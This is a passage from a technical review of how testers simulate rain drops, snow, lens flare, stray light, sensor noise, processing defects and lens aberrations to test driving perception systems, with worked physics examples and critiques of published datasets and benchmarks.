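Few synthetic rain programs include drops on the glass, probably because their optics are hard to simulate. A drop gathers light from a much wider area than the photograph covers, so the program has to generate the scenery outside the frame. It also needs the depth of the whole scene, and in a video the drops must merge, run and disappear under the wipers.

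Photographing real drops is often easier than simulating them, and a tester with a camera and a spray bottle may not need simulation at all for this hazard. *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) used a glass plate sprayed with water, 5 to 25 centimetres from the camera, and includes pictures focused on the drops and pictures focused on the background. *Raindrops on Windshield* (Soboleva and Shipitko, 2021) provides 8,190 real images, 3,390 of them with drops, and marks the areas that the drops cover. This collection suits tests of whether a system detects that its view is obstructed.

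### Falling snow

Snowflakes fall at only about 1 metre per second. During a 10-millisecond exposure, a flake 5 metres away moves 2 pixels down the image of the same 1,000-pixel camera. The car's speed matters more. At 50 km/h, the car advances 14 centimetres during the exposure, which shifts a flake 5 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side by another 6 pixels, away from the centre of the image.

von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann, in *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images*, take this motion into account. Their program rebuilds the photographed scene in 3D from a depth map, fills the space in front of the camera with flakes and moves them according to gravity, wind and the car's speed. It averages about 30 intermediate images to produce the motion blur. Because the flakes have positions in space, nearby cars correctly hide the flakes behind them.

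The snowfall rate determines the number of flakes and their sizes. To find the number of flakes in a cubic metre of air, the paper calculates the mass of snow in that volume, 0.47 grams for normal snowfall of 1 mm per hour (measured as water), and divides it by the average mass of a flake. It gives that average as 0.2 grams, which probably should be 0.2 milligrams, because a 0.2-gram flake would melt into a drop 7 mm wide. The printed value gives about two flakes per cubic metre, while 0.2 milligrams gives about 2,350.

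The flake sizes also need correcting. The program draws them from a standard distribution that, according to *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025), describes the diameter of the melted flakes. *DenoiseCP-Net*, which simulates snow for lidar, multiplies the values by 1 for wet, compact snow and by up to 5 for dry, feathery flakes. Without this factor, dry flakes are much too small.

The team also photographed real snowfall and adjusted the simulation by hand until it looked similar. Individual flakes matched well side by side, but this was only a visual check. As the simulated snow and fog became denser, a detector's average precision on 468 KITTI images fell from 70.5 to 3.7 percent. Fog caused much of the decline, so the lowest score is little evidence of how snow alone affects the detector.

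Most artificial snow is still an overlay on a clear picture. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, adds haze and then snow to recordings from Swiss cities. This is a sensible way to test whether a program can remove flakes, because the clean original is available for comparison, but the streets have no snow on them.

### Lying snow

Snow on the ground changes what the system has to recognise, and an overlay of falling flakes does not reproduce these changes. Snow covers lane markings and kerbs, and ploughs leave banks that narrow the road. A lane detector may mistake dark tyre tracks for the edges of a lane. Fresh snow also reflects 80 to 90 percent of the light, compared with roughly 10 percent for asphalt, so the camera shortens its exposure and people and cars look darker. Light reflected from the ground brightens the undersides of objects. A white car that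 is easy to see against asphalt may be almost invisible against snow.

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) imitates snow deposits with an Albumentations function that overexposes the bright regions of a photograph, then adds flakes and removes most of the colour. This shortcut can misplace the snow, because brightness does not reliably indicate where snow settles. It can whiten a pale wall and leave dark asphalt bare, and it makes white lane markings more visible when real snow would hide them.

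Rendering can place snow correctly within a scene. *SnowyLane* (2025) adds an adjustable snow layer to rural roads in the CARLA simulator, with three levels of cover. At the lowest level, snow covers the surroundings, but the road is only wet and its markings are visible. The middle level has tyre tracks and partly hidden markings. At the highest, snow hides both the markings and the asphalt, so a system has to infer the lane from other cues, such as roadside posts. These levels describe what is visible to the camera, so they are more useful for a lane detector than a snowfall rate would be.

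*Weather-Magician* (2025) adds snow to a 3D reconstruction of a real place. It spreads the snow over surfaces and makes it more opaque so that the ground doesn't show through. This sometimes makes snow behind an object appear in front of it, which could hide part of a pedestrian.

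## Lens flare, sun glare and stray light

A low sun can spoil an image even in clear air because some of its light strays from its intended path inside the camera's optics, whereas fog and rain alter light before it reaches the camera. A white blob pasted onto a photograph usually has the wrong brightness or position for real glare, even though it may look similar. To get both right, a tester needs to know a good deal about the particular camera.

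### Five effects with different causes

A single patch of glare often combines several effects, including ghosts. These appear when light bounces off one lens surface and then another before reaching the sensor. They take the shape of the lens opening, so they look like discs or polygons. Wu, He and colleagues (2020) explain in *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* that ghosts typically lie on the line through the light source and the centre of the image. They move in the opposite direction to the source.

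Dust and scratches on the lens scatter light into a haze and thin rays that surround the light source and move with it. If the lens opening is a polygon, diffraction (the bending of light around the opening's edges) adds a star shape. *Flare7K* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that greasy smears can act as a grating and draw a streak across the whole frame at night.

Veiling glare is faint stray light that covers a large part of the image and lowers its contrast. Saturation happens later, in the sensor.

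The effects also cause different failures. Knappen (2023), in *Comprehensive stray light (flare) testing*, notes that stray light can introduce phantom objects, and Dai and colleagues warn that stereo matching may mistake scattered light for a close obstacle. Saturation erases a pedestrian from the pixel values, whereas a faint ghost does not. A tester should therefore record how much stray light an image contains and which pixels are saturated.

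### How many ghosts, and how bright

Light must reflect an even number of times to reach the sensor, because after an odd number it is travelling back out of the lens. With two reflections, it bounces backwards off one surface and then forwards off another nearer the front. Each pair of surfaces can therefore produce one ghost, so n surfaces can produce n(n − 1)/2. A lens with six separate glass elements has 12 surfaces and 66 possible ghosts.

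The brightness of lens flare reflections depends mostly on the lens coatings, which typically reduce the 4 percent reflectance of bare glass to less than 1 percent, according to Wu and colleagues. If each surface reflects 0.5 percent of the light that hits it, two reflections leave 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025 percent, of the original light.

A high sun has a luminance of about 1.6 billion candelas per square metre (cd/m²), the unit for the brightness of a surface. After two reflections, 40,000 cd/m² would remain if the ghost were as small as the sun's own image. If the ghost is out of focus and covers 100 times that area, it adds 400 cd/m². A sunlit road has a luminance of about 3,000 cd/m², so the ghost is visible but faint. The result changes quickly with the coating:

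| Reflectance of each surface | Light left after two reflections | Light added by the ghost | Compared with the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0025% | 400 cd/m² | 13% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1,600 cd/m² | 53% |
| 4% (uncoated) | 0.16% | 25,600 cd/m² | 853% |

The sun is about half a degree wide, so this ghost is about 5 degrees wide. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the ghost is 93 pixels wide, roughly the height of an adult 19 metres away. A low sun is dimmer than a high one, but it also lights a level road at a slant, so the road usually darkens more than the sun does and the ghost stands out more.

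Four reflections at 0.5 percent each leave 40,000 times less light than two, so simulations can usually ignore them.

### A veil over the whole frame

Veiling glare reduces contrast most in shaded areas. Suppose the optics scatter 1 percent of the sun's light evenly over an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. With the same focal length, the sun's image covers about 68 pixels, so every pixel gains roughly 1.6 billion × 68/2,073,600 × 0.01, or 525 cd/m². The contrast of a pedestrian's coat at 100 cd/m² against a shaded wall at 200 cd/m² then weakens from −0.5 to −0.14.

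Real stray light is stronger near the source. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how it falls off with distance. They covered a lamp with cardboard except for a hole 2 mm wide, photographed it at several exposures and merged the pictures into one that had no saturated pixels. A perfect camera would show a bright dot on black, so any other light in the picture is glare. They then fitted a glare spread function,

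g(r) = p₁δ(r) + p₂ exp(−p₃ r^p₄),

where r is the distance from the dot in pixels and p₁ to p₄ are the fitted numbers. The first term is the light that lands in the right place, and the second is a halo that fades with distance.

Convolving a linear-light image with g spreads a halo from every bright pixel over all the others. A light in one corner can affect the opposite corner, so g has to be twice as wide and high as the image. The program also has to pad the image with black, because the usual fast convolution method treats opposite edges as neighbours and would otherwise create a false halo on the far side.

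Alam and colleagues use the function to remove glare, but it can also add glare. It requires only a few measurements of the camera, but its halo is the same in every direction and at every position, so it cannot reproduce ghosts or streaks.

An ordinary photograph stores the sun as no brighter than a white cloud, so a halo calculated from the photograph is practically invisible unless the tester first restores the sun's real luminance.

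### Tracing rays through the lens

*Physically-Based Real-Time Lens Flare Rendering* (Hullin, Eisemann and colleagues, 2011) calculates ghosts from a lens prescription, which gives the curvature, position and glass of every surface. The program lists all pairs of reflecting surfaces. For each pair, it sends a grid of parallel rays into the front of the lens, as if from a distant lamp or the sun, and follows them from surface to surface in the order that produces that pair's ghost. At each surface it calculates the ray's new direction and how much light the ray keeps.

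The rays arrive at the sensor as a distorted grid. The program spreads the light from each cell of the original grid over the area the cell now covers, making it brighter if the cell has shrunk and fainter if it has grown. It removes the parts that missed a lens element or hit the aperture blades. It repeats the calculation for at least three wavelengths, because glass and coatings affect each colour differently. Finally, it adds all the ghosts together.

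This method works for very complex lenses, such as a Canon zoom with 312 ghosts. Even at the highest quality, a picture takes at most a few seconds to render. Lee and Eisemann later replaced most of the ray tracing with a simpler matrix calculation that is faster but coarser (*Practical Real-Time Lens-Flare Rendering*, 2013).

The renderings look very similar to photographs taken through the Canon lens, but the comparison was only visual. The brightness of the simulated ghosts is uncertain because manufacturers keep their coatings secret, so Hullin and colleagues assumed a single layer of magnesium fluoride on every surface. On ordinary glass, such a layer reflects at least 1.4 percent of the light. If the real coating reflects 0.5 percent, the simulated ghosts are about eight times too bright, because the light that forms a ghost reflects twice.

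The method also needs the shape of the lens opening, which it uses to calculate the star pattern around the light source. It does not predict the star's size or brightness, so the user sets both by hand. For a car camera, a tester would probably have to ask the manufacturer for the lens prescription and coating data, or measure the flare instead.

### Simulated dirt and photographed ghosts

Wu and colleagues avoid the need for a prescription by treating scattering and ghosts separately. For scattering, they draw a round lens opening and cover it with random dots and lines that stand for dust and scratches. Wave optics gives the image of a point of light through this opening:

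PSF = |F{A · exp(iφ)}|²

The point spread function (PSF) is the resulting pattern, F is the Fourier transform, A is how much light each part of the opening lets through, and φ is the wave's phase shift, which depends on the light's position and on focus. The program repeats the calculation for 73 wavelengths from violet to red and combines the results according to the sensor's colour response.

To capture ghosts, the team mounted a phone camera on a motorised stage in a dark room and turned it past a bright lamp, from −75 to 75 degrees in steps of 0.15 degrees. This produced 1,000 pictures that contain only the lamp and its flare. The program then converts an ordinary photograph approximately to linear light and adds a flare picture and some noise.

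The photographed ghosts include the effects of the real coatings, whereas ray tracing relies on guesses about them. But the ghosts are specific to that phone's lens and others of the same design, so a tester using a different camera would have to repeat the session with it. The dirt is random, so it is plausible but does not match the dirt on any particular lens.

Wu and colleagues also shift, rotate and stretch the flares at random to vary the images used to train a flare-removal network. In a test image, these changes can move the ghosts off the line through the sun and the image centre, so a tester should instead choose the dark-room picture that matches the sun's position.

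### Artists' templates

The earliest programs blended ready-made rings and halos into the image along that line, according to *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, a 2025 work on spacecraft cameras. Flare7K is a much more carefully made set of flares for night scenes. Dai and colleagues took hundreds of reference photographs with phones and cameras and sorted the flares into 25 types of scattering and 10 types of ghost. They measured features such as how the glow fades with distance from the lamp, then recreated each type with a plug-in for the video program Adobe After Effects. They made 200 variations of each type, for a total of 7,000 templates.

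Applying flare templates requires no information about the camera, so the user cannot tell from the result whether that camera would ever produce the flare. The templates resemble real night flares, but they do not specify how bright a flare should be for a lamp of known strength.

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FlareX*, address the brightness. They used the 3D program Blender to make 9,500 templates of 95 types. Before adding one to a photograph, their program estimates the distance d to the lamp and its angle θ from the camera's axis, and scales the flare according to the law of illumination,

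E = I cos θ / d²,

where I is the lamp's intensity and E the light reaching the lens. A lamp twice as far away therefore causes a quarter as much flare. The program has to assume the camera's field of view to find θ, and takes d from an estimated depth map. This suits street lamps but not the sun, which is equally bright from anywhere on the road and has no meaningful depth in such a map.

Qu and colleagues also built 60 scenes in Blender and rendered 3,000 pairs of images with and without flare. The flare changes as the virtual camera moves, so its position fits the scene, but it comes from a plug-in rather than the prescription of a real lens. Qu and colleagues trained four networks on FlareX and on each of four earlier datasets, then tested them on real flare. Every network performed best when trained on FlareX, which beat the best earlier dataset by 0.2 to 1.4 decibels in peak signal-to-noise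 ratio. This suggests that FlareX's variety is useful, but testing a particular car also requires flare that matches its camera.

Ma and Aelterman (2024), in *Lens Flare-Aware Detector in Autonomous Driving*, added lens flare to 10,000 street photographs from BDD100K to test a YOLOv5 detector. They placed a flare from Wu and colleagues at the brightest part of each day image, and Flare7K templates at up to six light sources in night images. The detector's average precision for vehicles was 0.64 under at least moderate flare and 0.59 under severe flare. For traffic lights, it rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

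The rise does not mean that flare helps. Ma and Aelterman calculated these scores from samples of the objects the detector had reported, so a traffic light completely hidden by flare could drop out of the calculation. They also noticed that many detections under the strongest flare were low-confidence detections of background, which are easy to reject. The brightest part of a daytime image may also be a cloud or a white van, in which case there is no sun to cause the flare.

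### Adding flare before the pixels clip

Like fog, flare belongs in linear light, before the camera clips and tone-maps the image. A program that adds it to the finished file gets the contrast wrong. Suppose flare adds 10 percent of the sensor's maximum to three surfaces in an sRGB image:

| Surface | Linear value before | Stored value before | Correct stored value with flare | Stored value if the program adds 35 |
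|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep shadow | 0.01 | 25 | 93 | 60 |
| Asphalt | 0.1 | 89 | 124 | 124 |
| Pale wall | 0.6 | 203 | 218 | 238 |

The correct calculation reduces the difference between the shadow and the asphalt from 64 levels to 31. Adding 35 to the stored values leaves the difference at 64, so a person in the shadow is much easier to see than in real glare. It also makes the wall too bright, and the wall saturates too early.

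Clipping causes another error if the edit has to imitate a camera that shortens its exposure when the sun appears. A cloud 1.4 times as bright as the sensor can record is stored with a linear value of 1. At half the exposure its value should be 0.7, but halving the stored value gives 0.5, so the white cloud turns grey. Using an unprocessed image taken at a short exposure, or a rendered image, avoids this problem.

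Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, added glare to finished images to test five models that answer questions about traffic scenes. Their formula is

I′ = clip(I + α · 255 · exp(−((x − cₓ)² + (y − c_y)²)/2r²), 0, 255).

Here, I is the stored pixel value and (cₓ, c_y) is the centre of the glare, which the program picks at random. The radius r is between 150 and 300 pixels, and the strength α is between 1 and 1.5. The centre is pure white even at the lowest strength. On asphalt with a stored value of 89, the white disc has a radius of about 140 to 390 pixels. The glare can appear on a tree or in the middle of the road, without a sun or ghosts.

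The effect on accuracy depended strongly on the questions. The first pair of columns below is for NuScenes-QA-mini, which asks about objects, numbers and directions, and the second is for DrivingVQA, which draws on French driving theory tests (accuracy in percent):

| Model | NuScenes-QA-mini, clean | With glare | DrivingVQA, clean | With glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
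| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 50.4 | 50.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 45.5 | 45.0 |

The losses on the first dataset are real failures, but placing a white disc at random mainly tests what happens when part of the picture is missing. The stable scores on the second dataset do not show that the models can cope with glare, because some questions may be answerable from knowledge of driving rules alone.

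### The dashboard in the windscreen

A camera behind the windscreen can also record a reflection of the dashboard. If the glass slopes at 30 degrees to the horizontal, a line of sight straight ahead meets it at 60 degrees from the normal and reflects steeply down to the top of the dashboard. At this angle, the glass reflects about 15 percent of the light.

A matte surface that reflects a share ρ of the illumination E has a luminance of ρE/π. If 80,000 lux of sunlight reach the dashboard, black plastic that reflects 5 percent has a luminance of about 1,300 cd/m², and its reflection in the glass adds about 190 cd/m² to the scene behind the glass. White paper that reflects 80 percent has a luminance of about 20,000 cd/m², and its reflection adds about 3,000 cd/m², as much as the luminance of the sunlit road. Where the paper's reflection covers a dark car, the car's contrast with the road weakens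 from −0.9 to −0.4.

The reflection is slightly out of focus, but the edges of the paper remain easy to recognise. If the light travels 50 cm from the paper to the lens, the lens opening is 3 mm and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, each point blurs into a disc about 6 pixels wide.

To render the dashboard's reflection in the windscreen, a tester needs to model the dashboard, any objects on it, the curved glass, and the dark hood that shields many driver-assistance cameras from such reflections. At a 60-degree angle of incidence, the reflected light is strongly polarised, so a polarising filter on the camera changes the reflection's brightness. Alternatively, a tester can photograph the view through a parked car's windscreen with the dashboard uncovered and then covered in black velvet. Subtracting the second image from the first in linear light leaves the reflection, which the tester can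 add to other images from the same camera.

### Measuring a camera's stray light

Measurements can replace much of the guesswork about lenses and coatings. IEEE Std 2020-2024, a standard for automotive image quality, describes test methods (IEEE, 2025). According to the IEEE Standards Association, it covers flare and the effects of installing a camera in a vehicle.

Stray light is usually measured by placing a small, bright lamp in a dark room and turning the camera so that the light arrives from many angles. According to Imatest's *Stray Light Standards and Recommendations*, the standard defines two measures. Flare intensity compares the stray light with an image of a matte white surface, and normalised flare compares it with a direct image of the lamp. Normalised flare is more convenient for making test images, because multiplying the measured values by the sun's luminance gives the light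 to add at each pixel. For example, with a sun of 1.6 billion cd/m², a normalised flare of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ gives a ghost of 400 cd/m².

The lamp should look as large as the sun. If it is half as wide, a blurred ghost receives only a quarter as much light relative to the lamp's luminance, so the measurement underestimates the sun's ghosts. Knappen also discusses how the size and brightness of the source affect the measurement.

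Testers should also check which parts of the camera a measurement includes. ISO (2017) distinguishes veiling glare, which comes from the lens, from image flare, which also includes the camera body, the sensor and image processing. If a program will add the flare in linear light, the measurement should include the lens, body and sensor but not the processing, which would otherwise be applied twice.

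A clean lens in a laboratory has less stray light than the same lens behind an old windscreen. The testing company DXOMARK offers a test bench that can include the windscreen. Braun (2019), in *The IEEE P2020 working group on automotive image quality*, asked which optical properties of windscreens were ready for simulation, and listed ageing and dirt among the topics to consider.

### Detectors and sign readers in real glare

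The GLARE dataset contains 2,157 real images of American traffic signs in sun glare, taken from dashboard cameras around Orlando. In *GLARE*, Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) tested seven detectors on part of the dataset after training them on GLARE, on LISA (an older American sign dataset without strong glare) or on both. The average score (mean AP) was 34.7 percent with LISA alone, 59.2 percent with GLARE alone and 67.9 percent with both.

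Sun glare probably does affect detection noticeably, as Gray and colleagues conclude, but their experiment does not measure by how much, because it has no images of the same signs without glare. LISA's images also come from different cameras and roads, so the detectors trained on it would probably have lost accuracy on Orlando's signs even without glare. About half of the sign types appear in only one video, so for some of them the training and test images come from the same drive.

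*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, raises two further problems with GLARE. The glare is mostly in the sky and not on the signs, and each image has a label for only one sign, although many show several. A correct detection of an unlabelled sign may therefore count as a false alarm.

*HDR4CV* (Hanji, Alam and colleagues, 2021) provides a better-controlled set of four scenes, each photographed several times under different lighting, including glare and uniform light. The uniform images provide labels for the others. Alam and colleagues tested object detection, lane detection and other tasks on one scene, a tunnel, and performance dropped sharply at the highest exposures. They used each algorithm's own output under uniform light as ground truth, so an object missed in both images did not count as an error.

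Real images can also be used to test whether a system notices that glare has degraded its view, which is the issue in NHTSA's Tesla investigation. Yahiaoui, Uřičář and colleagues (*Let The Sunshine in*, 2020) collected images for detecting sun glare with the cameras around a car. Abolfazli Esfahani (*Robust Glare Detection*, 2021) gathered images from several cameras and noted that the appearance of glare varies with the camera, shutter speed and exposure. At night, glare also varies from moment to moment. *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera* (2025) selects drives through Zurich in which each street lamp causes a burst of flare as the car passes underneath. A single test image can't show this flicker.

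None of these studies compares a detector's failures under simulated and real glare in the same scene with the same camera. *VisionSIM* (2026) comes closest, but it simulates a depth sensor and does not involve a colour camera or an object detector. The spread of light from an infrared torch shone at the real sensor was measured at 49 positions, and the glare model interpolates between these measurements. *VisionSIM* then tests the model directly by comparing simulated depth measurements with real ones.

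The missing experiment, a comparison of real and simulated flare in the same scene, would be fairly simple with the sun just outside the frame. A tester could photograph a street from a tripod, then hold a small card between the sun and the lens and take a second photograph. As long as the card stays out of view, it removes the flare without changing the light on the street. The tester could then add simulated flare to a copy of the second photograph, for direct comparison with the first, and run the detector on all three images. With the sun inside the frame, the card would hide part of the scene, so that case needs another method.

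## Sensor, lens and image-processing defects

Besides stray light, a camera can introduce lens blur and distortion, sensor noise and dead pixels, and image-processing errors. Adding these defects to a finished photograph is easy, but the result is often wrong because a real camera's processing changes how most defects look.

### From photons to pixel values

If photons release N electrons in a pixel on average during an exposure, the actual number varies with a standard deviation of √N (shot noise). Heat releases D more electrons on average (the dark current), and their number varies in the same way. The pixel can hold at most F electrons, its full-well capacity. Reading out the charge adds read noise r, which has a standard deviation of σ electrons. The electronics then multiply the signal by a gain K and round it to a whole number (quantisation). The stored value is

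x = round(K · (min(n, F) + r)),

where n is a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean N + D. *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors* (2014) is a tutorial on simulating such noise in the two main types of sensor.

Rounding usually matters little in the raw data, meaning the sensor's output before processing. If a pixel holds 10,000 electrons and the converter has 4,096 levels, each level represents 2.4 electrons, and rounding adds an error of about 0.7 electrons. Apart from rounding, the signal-to-noise ratio of an unsaturated pixel is

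SNR = N / √(N + D + σ²).

At night, a pixel might collect 100 electrons. With a read noise of 2 electrons and negligible dark current, its signal-to-noise ratio is 100/√104, or about 10. In daylight, the same pixel might collect 10,000 electrons, for a ratio of about 100. Dividing the daylight value by 100 gives the right brightness for night, but it also divides the noise by 100, so the ratio stays near 100. The dimmed photograph therefore has about ten times the signal-to-noise ratio of a real night image, and a detector that works on it may still fail at night.

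To correct this, a program has to add the missing noise. Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Rawgment*, derive how much to add for any change in light or gain, given the noise already in the photograph. In the example, the dimmed pixel has a noise variance of 1 and the real night pixel has 104, so the program adds noise with a variance of 103.

Blurring an image causes a similar error. Averaging 25 pixels that each collected 100 electrons reduces the noise from about 10 electrons to 2. In real motion blur, each pixel still collects its own 100 electrons, so the noise stays at 10. Yoshimura and colleagues restore this noise too. They trained a person detector on 18,880 images, mostly taken in ordinary light, and tested it on 2,800 that were extremely dark or had very high contrast, about half of them with strong camera shake. Their method doubled the detector's accuracy. This shows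 that the method is useful for training, but doesn't directly validate the images as tests.

*VALERIE22* (2023), a set of rendered street scenes, adds noise of equal strength to every pixel before tone mapping. If that strength is right for a pixel that collects 100 electrons, it is ten times too weak for one that collects 10,000. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) uses a more realistic method, which calculates the shot noise and takes the rest from dark frames (pictures recorded without light). The result therefore includes any stripes or other patterns specific to that sensor.

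Heat makes dark frames worse because dark current roughly doubles with every 6 to 8 °C of warming. A sensor that releases 50 electrons per pixel per second at 25 °C might release 1,600 at 60 °C behind a hot windscreen. That adds only 16 electrons in a 10-millisecond exposure, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio in the night example from 9.8 to 9.1. A few pixels leak far more charge than the rest and appear as bright dots.

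### Raw data or the finished picture

A simulated dead pixel looks different depending on whether it is added before or after the camera processes the image. Each sensor pixel measures only one colour, and the processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing). If a red pixel is dead and the processor uses simple averaging, the image loses all the red at that pixel, half the red at the four pixels beside it, and a quarter at the four diagonal neighbours. This produces a small coloured blotch, whereas setting one pixel of the finished image to black produces a sharp dot. Many cameras also keep a list of dead pixels and fill them in, so a realistic test should use pixels that are not on the list.

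Processing also changes noise. Mildenhall, Hedman and colleagues (2021), in *NeRF in the Dark*, note that it smooths detail, clips highlights and distorts the simple noise of raw data. *ILLRAW* (2026) adds that noise reduction can remove fine structures, especially in dark areas and near overexposed ones. Noise reduction may therefore erase a distant pedestrian at night, an effect that adding grain to a finished image cannot reproduce.

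Injecting the defect into real raw data avoids these errors, provided that the tester then applies the target camera's processing. However, raw files are scarce. The raw datasets PASCAL RAW and LOD contain 4,259 and 2,230 images, while the processed collection ImageNet has more than a million (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025, *RAW-Adapter*).

When only finished images are available, a program can estimate the raw data by reversing the processing. Brooks, Mildenhall and colleagues developed this approach in *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising* to train noise-reduction software. The program undoes the tone curve and colour corrections, and keeps only one colour value per pixel. It can then add the defect and process the image again. *Practical Blind Image Denoising via Swin-Conv-UNet and Data Synthesis* (2022) adds shot and read noise in this way. The processing system in *Modular Neural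 Image Signal Processing* (2025) includes a simple version of the reversal that uses an inverse brightness curve and a fitted colour conversion.

Recovered raw data is a good compromise for noise and moderate darkening, but reversing the camera's processing can't restore clipped highlights or detail lost to noise reduction and compression. The tester should add noise only after any resizing, because enlarging a noisy image makes the noise in neighbouring pixels similar, and shrinking the image reduces it by averaging.

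Cui and colleagues built a benchmark, RAW-Bench, that injects 17 kinds of defect and bad weather into raw data. One version, based on PASCAL RAW, tests detectors for three kinds of object. For sensor damage, the program draws black lines and white dots. For vignetting, it darkens the edges, and for chromatic aberration, it distorts the red, green and blue images by different amounts. (In the printed noise formula, the signal appears twice, once as the image and once as the mean of the noise, so anyone who reuses it should set that mean to zero.)

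The benchmark also makes it possible to compare the same defects under different processing. The table shows the results of one detector, RetinaNet, for raw data with only demosaicing, a conventional processor and two neural networks that replace the processor (mean AP in percent):

| Condition | Raw data | Conventional | Lite-ISP | InvISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.7 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 84.1 |
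| Low light | 80.3 | 81.9 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| Sensor noise | 86.2 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 85.5 |
| Sensor damage | 85.0 | 85.6 | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| Defocus | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Chromatic aberration | 81.9 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 76.4 |

The conventional processor and InvISP are only 2 points apart in normal light, but 11 points apart in low light. A low-light result therefore applies to a particular combination of sensor, processing and detector. Cui and colleagues trained the detectors for the test conditions, so a defect absent from the training data would probably lower the scores more.

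### Defects that depend on time

Many sensors read their rows one after another, so a moving object appears to lean to one side, a defect called rolling-shutter skew. Suppose a camera on the side of a car takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,080 rows, and another car passes 3 metres away at 50 km/h. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high covers 500 rows, which take about 9 milliseconds to read. In that time the car moves 43 pixels, so its wheels appear that far out of line with its roof. A renderer can reproduce the skew by computing each row for the moment the sensor would read it. To add the skew to a single photograph, a program also needs the speed and distance of every object.

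LED lamps flicker because they switch on and off many times a second. If a traffic light flashes 90 times a second for 1 millisecond each time, a camera with a 1-millisecond exposure records some of its light in about 18 percent of frames, and the lamp looks switched off in the rest. An exposure of just over 10 milliseconds always includes part of a flash, but it may overexpose the image on a bright day. To simulate the flicker, a program calculates how much of each image row's exposure overlaps with a flash, then dims the lamp and its reflections accordingly.

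Banding is a pattern of stripes that appears when the electronics treat rows or columns slightly differently. The program can simulate it by adding a small offset to each row or column of the raw data. Some stripes stay in the same place from frame to frame and others change, so a video test should specify which kind it shows.

Motion blur should be applied to linear light values, before clipping. If a lamp one pixel wide is 50 times as bright as the sensor can record and moves across 10 pixels during the exposure, each pixel receives five times the maximum, and the camera records a white streak. Blurring the clipped photograph instead spreads a value of 1 over 10 pixels, so each gets 0.1 and the streak is dull grey.

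### Blur from real lenses

Software usually imitates an out-of-focus lens by spreading each point of light over a uniform disc. Real lenses also have aberrations, which give the blur other shapes. Coma turns a point into a comet-like smear, astigmatism stretches it into a line or cross, and chromatic aberration adds coloured fringes to edges.

Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, created OpticsBench, a benchmark that uses the blur shapes produced by lens aberrations. They used Zernike polynomials, a set of standard surfaces over a circle that correspond to individual aberrations, to describe how the light wave is distorted as it leaves the lens. A Fourier transform then gives the blur pattern for each colour. They matched the patterns in size to the disc blur at the five severity levels of ImageNet-C, and tested about 70 networks on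 the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs.

Disc blur is a poor substitute for aberrations when comparing networks, because it ranks them in a different order. *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025) reports an average rank correlation of only 0.21 at level 4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Excluding networks trained specifically for robustness, the correlation ranged from 0.06 for coma to 0.36 for defocus combined with spherical aberration. A network that does well on disc blur may therefore do badly on a real lens. However, the blur in OpticsBench is very strong. Müller and colleagues regard it as an upper limit for a whole image, although small objects such as distant pedestrians can be affected as badly.

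The 2025 work also introduced a more realistic test, LensCorruptions. The team picked 100 of 718 published photographic lens designs, covering the full range of quality, and traced rays through each to find the blur at five positions from the centre to the edge. When these blurs were applied to 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes, the average score of eight object detectors fell from 47.0 to 38.6 percent. The score was 40.9 percent with blur from the centre of the lens and 35.7 percent with blur from near the edge.

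Accuracy closely followed MTF50, a standard measure of sharpness defined as the fineness of detail at which the lens halves the contrast. For image classification, the correlation was 0.86. This is useful to testers because lens makers already use MTF50. However, *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026) notes that other traditional measures, such as Zernike coefficients and the average wavefront error, do not predict how well vision software performs.

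Müller and colleagues left out sensor noise, processing and flare, and blurred finished photographs instead of linear light. They also applied one blur pattern to each whole image, treating the image as a small part of a larger picture, but a full driving image needs blur that changes from the centre to the edge. The lens designs are nominal, so they don't include faults from production or ageing.

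### Distortion, dirt and condensation

A lens or windscreen can also shift parts of the picture without blurring them. In its simplest form, radial lens distortion moves a point according to

x′ = x(1 + kr²), y′ = y(1 + kr²),

where x and y are the point's position divided by the focal length, and r is its distance from the image centre in the same units. With k = −0.1 and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 800 pixels from the centre moves inwards by 51 pixels. A pedestrian 30 metres away is only about 17 pixels wide, so the original box would miss them completely. The program has to move the labels along with the image. Becker and colleagues warn that the elastic distortion in common robustness tests leaves the labels in place, so part of the measured loss comes from the mismatch.

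Windscreen distortion is usually smaller and less regular, because it depends on the curvature and thickness of the glass. If the glass deflects light by 0.06 degrees, a point shifts by 1 pixel at this focal length. This shift hardly matters for finding a car, but it matters for measuring distance with two cameras. If the cameras are 30 centimetres apart, the position of an object 60 metres away differs by 5 pixels between the two images. An error of 1 pixel in that difference changes the measured distance to 50 or 75 metres.

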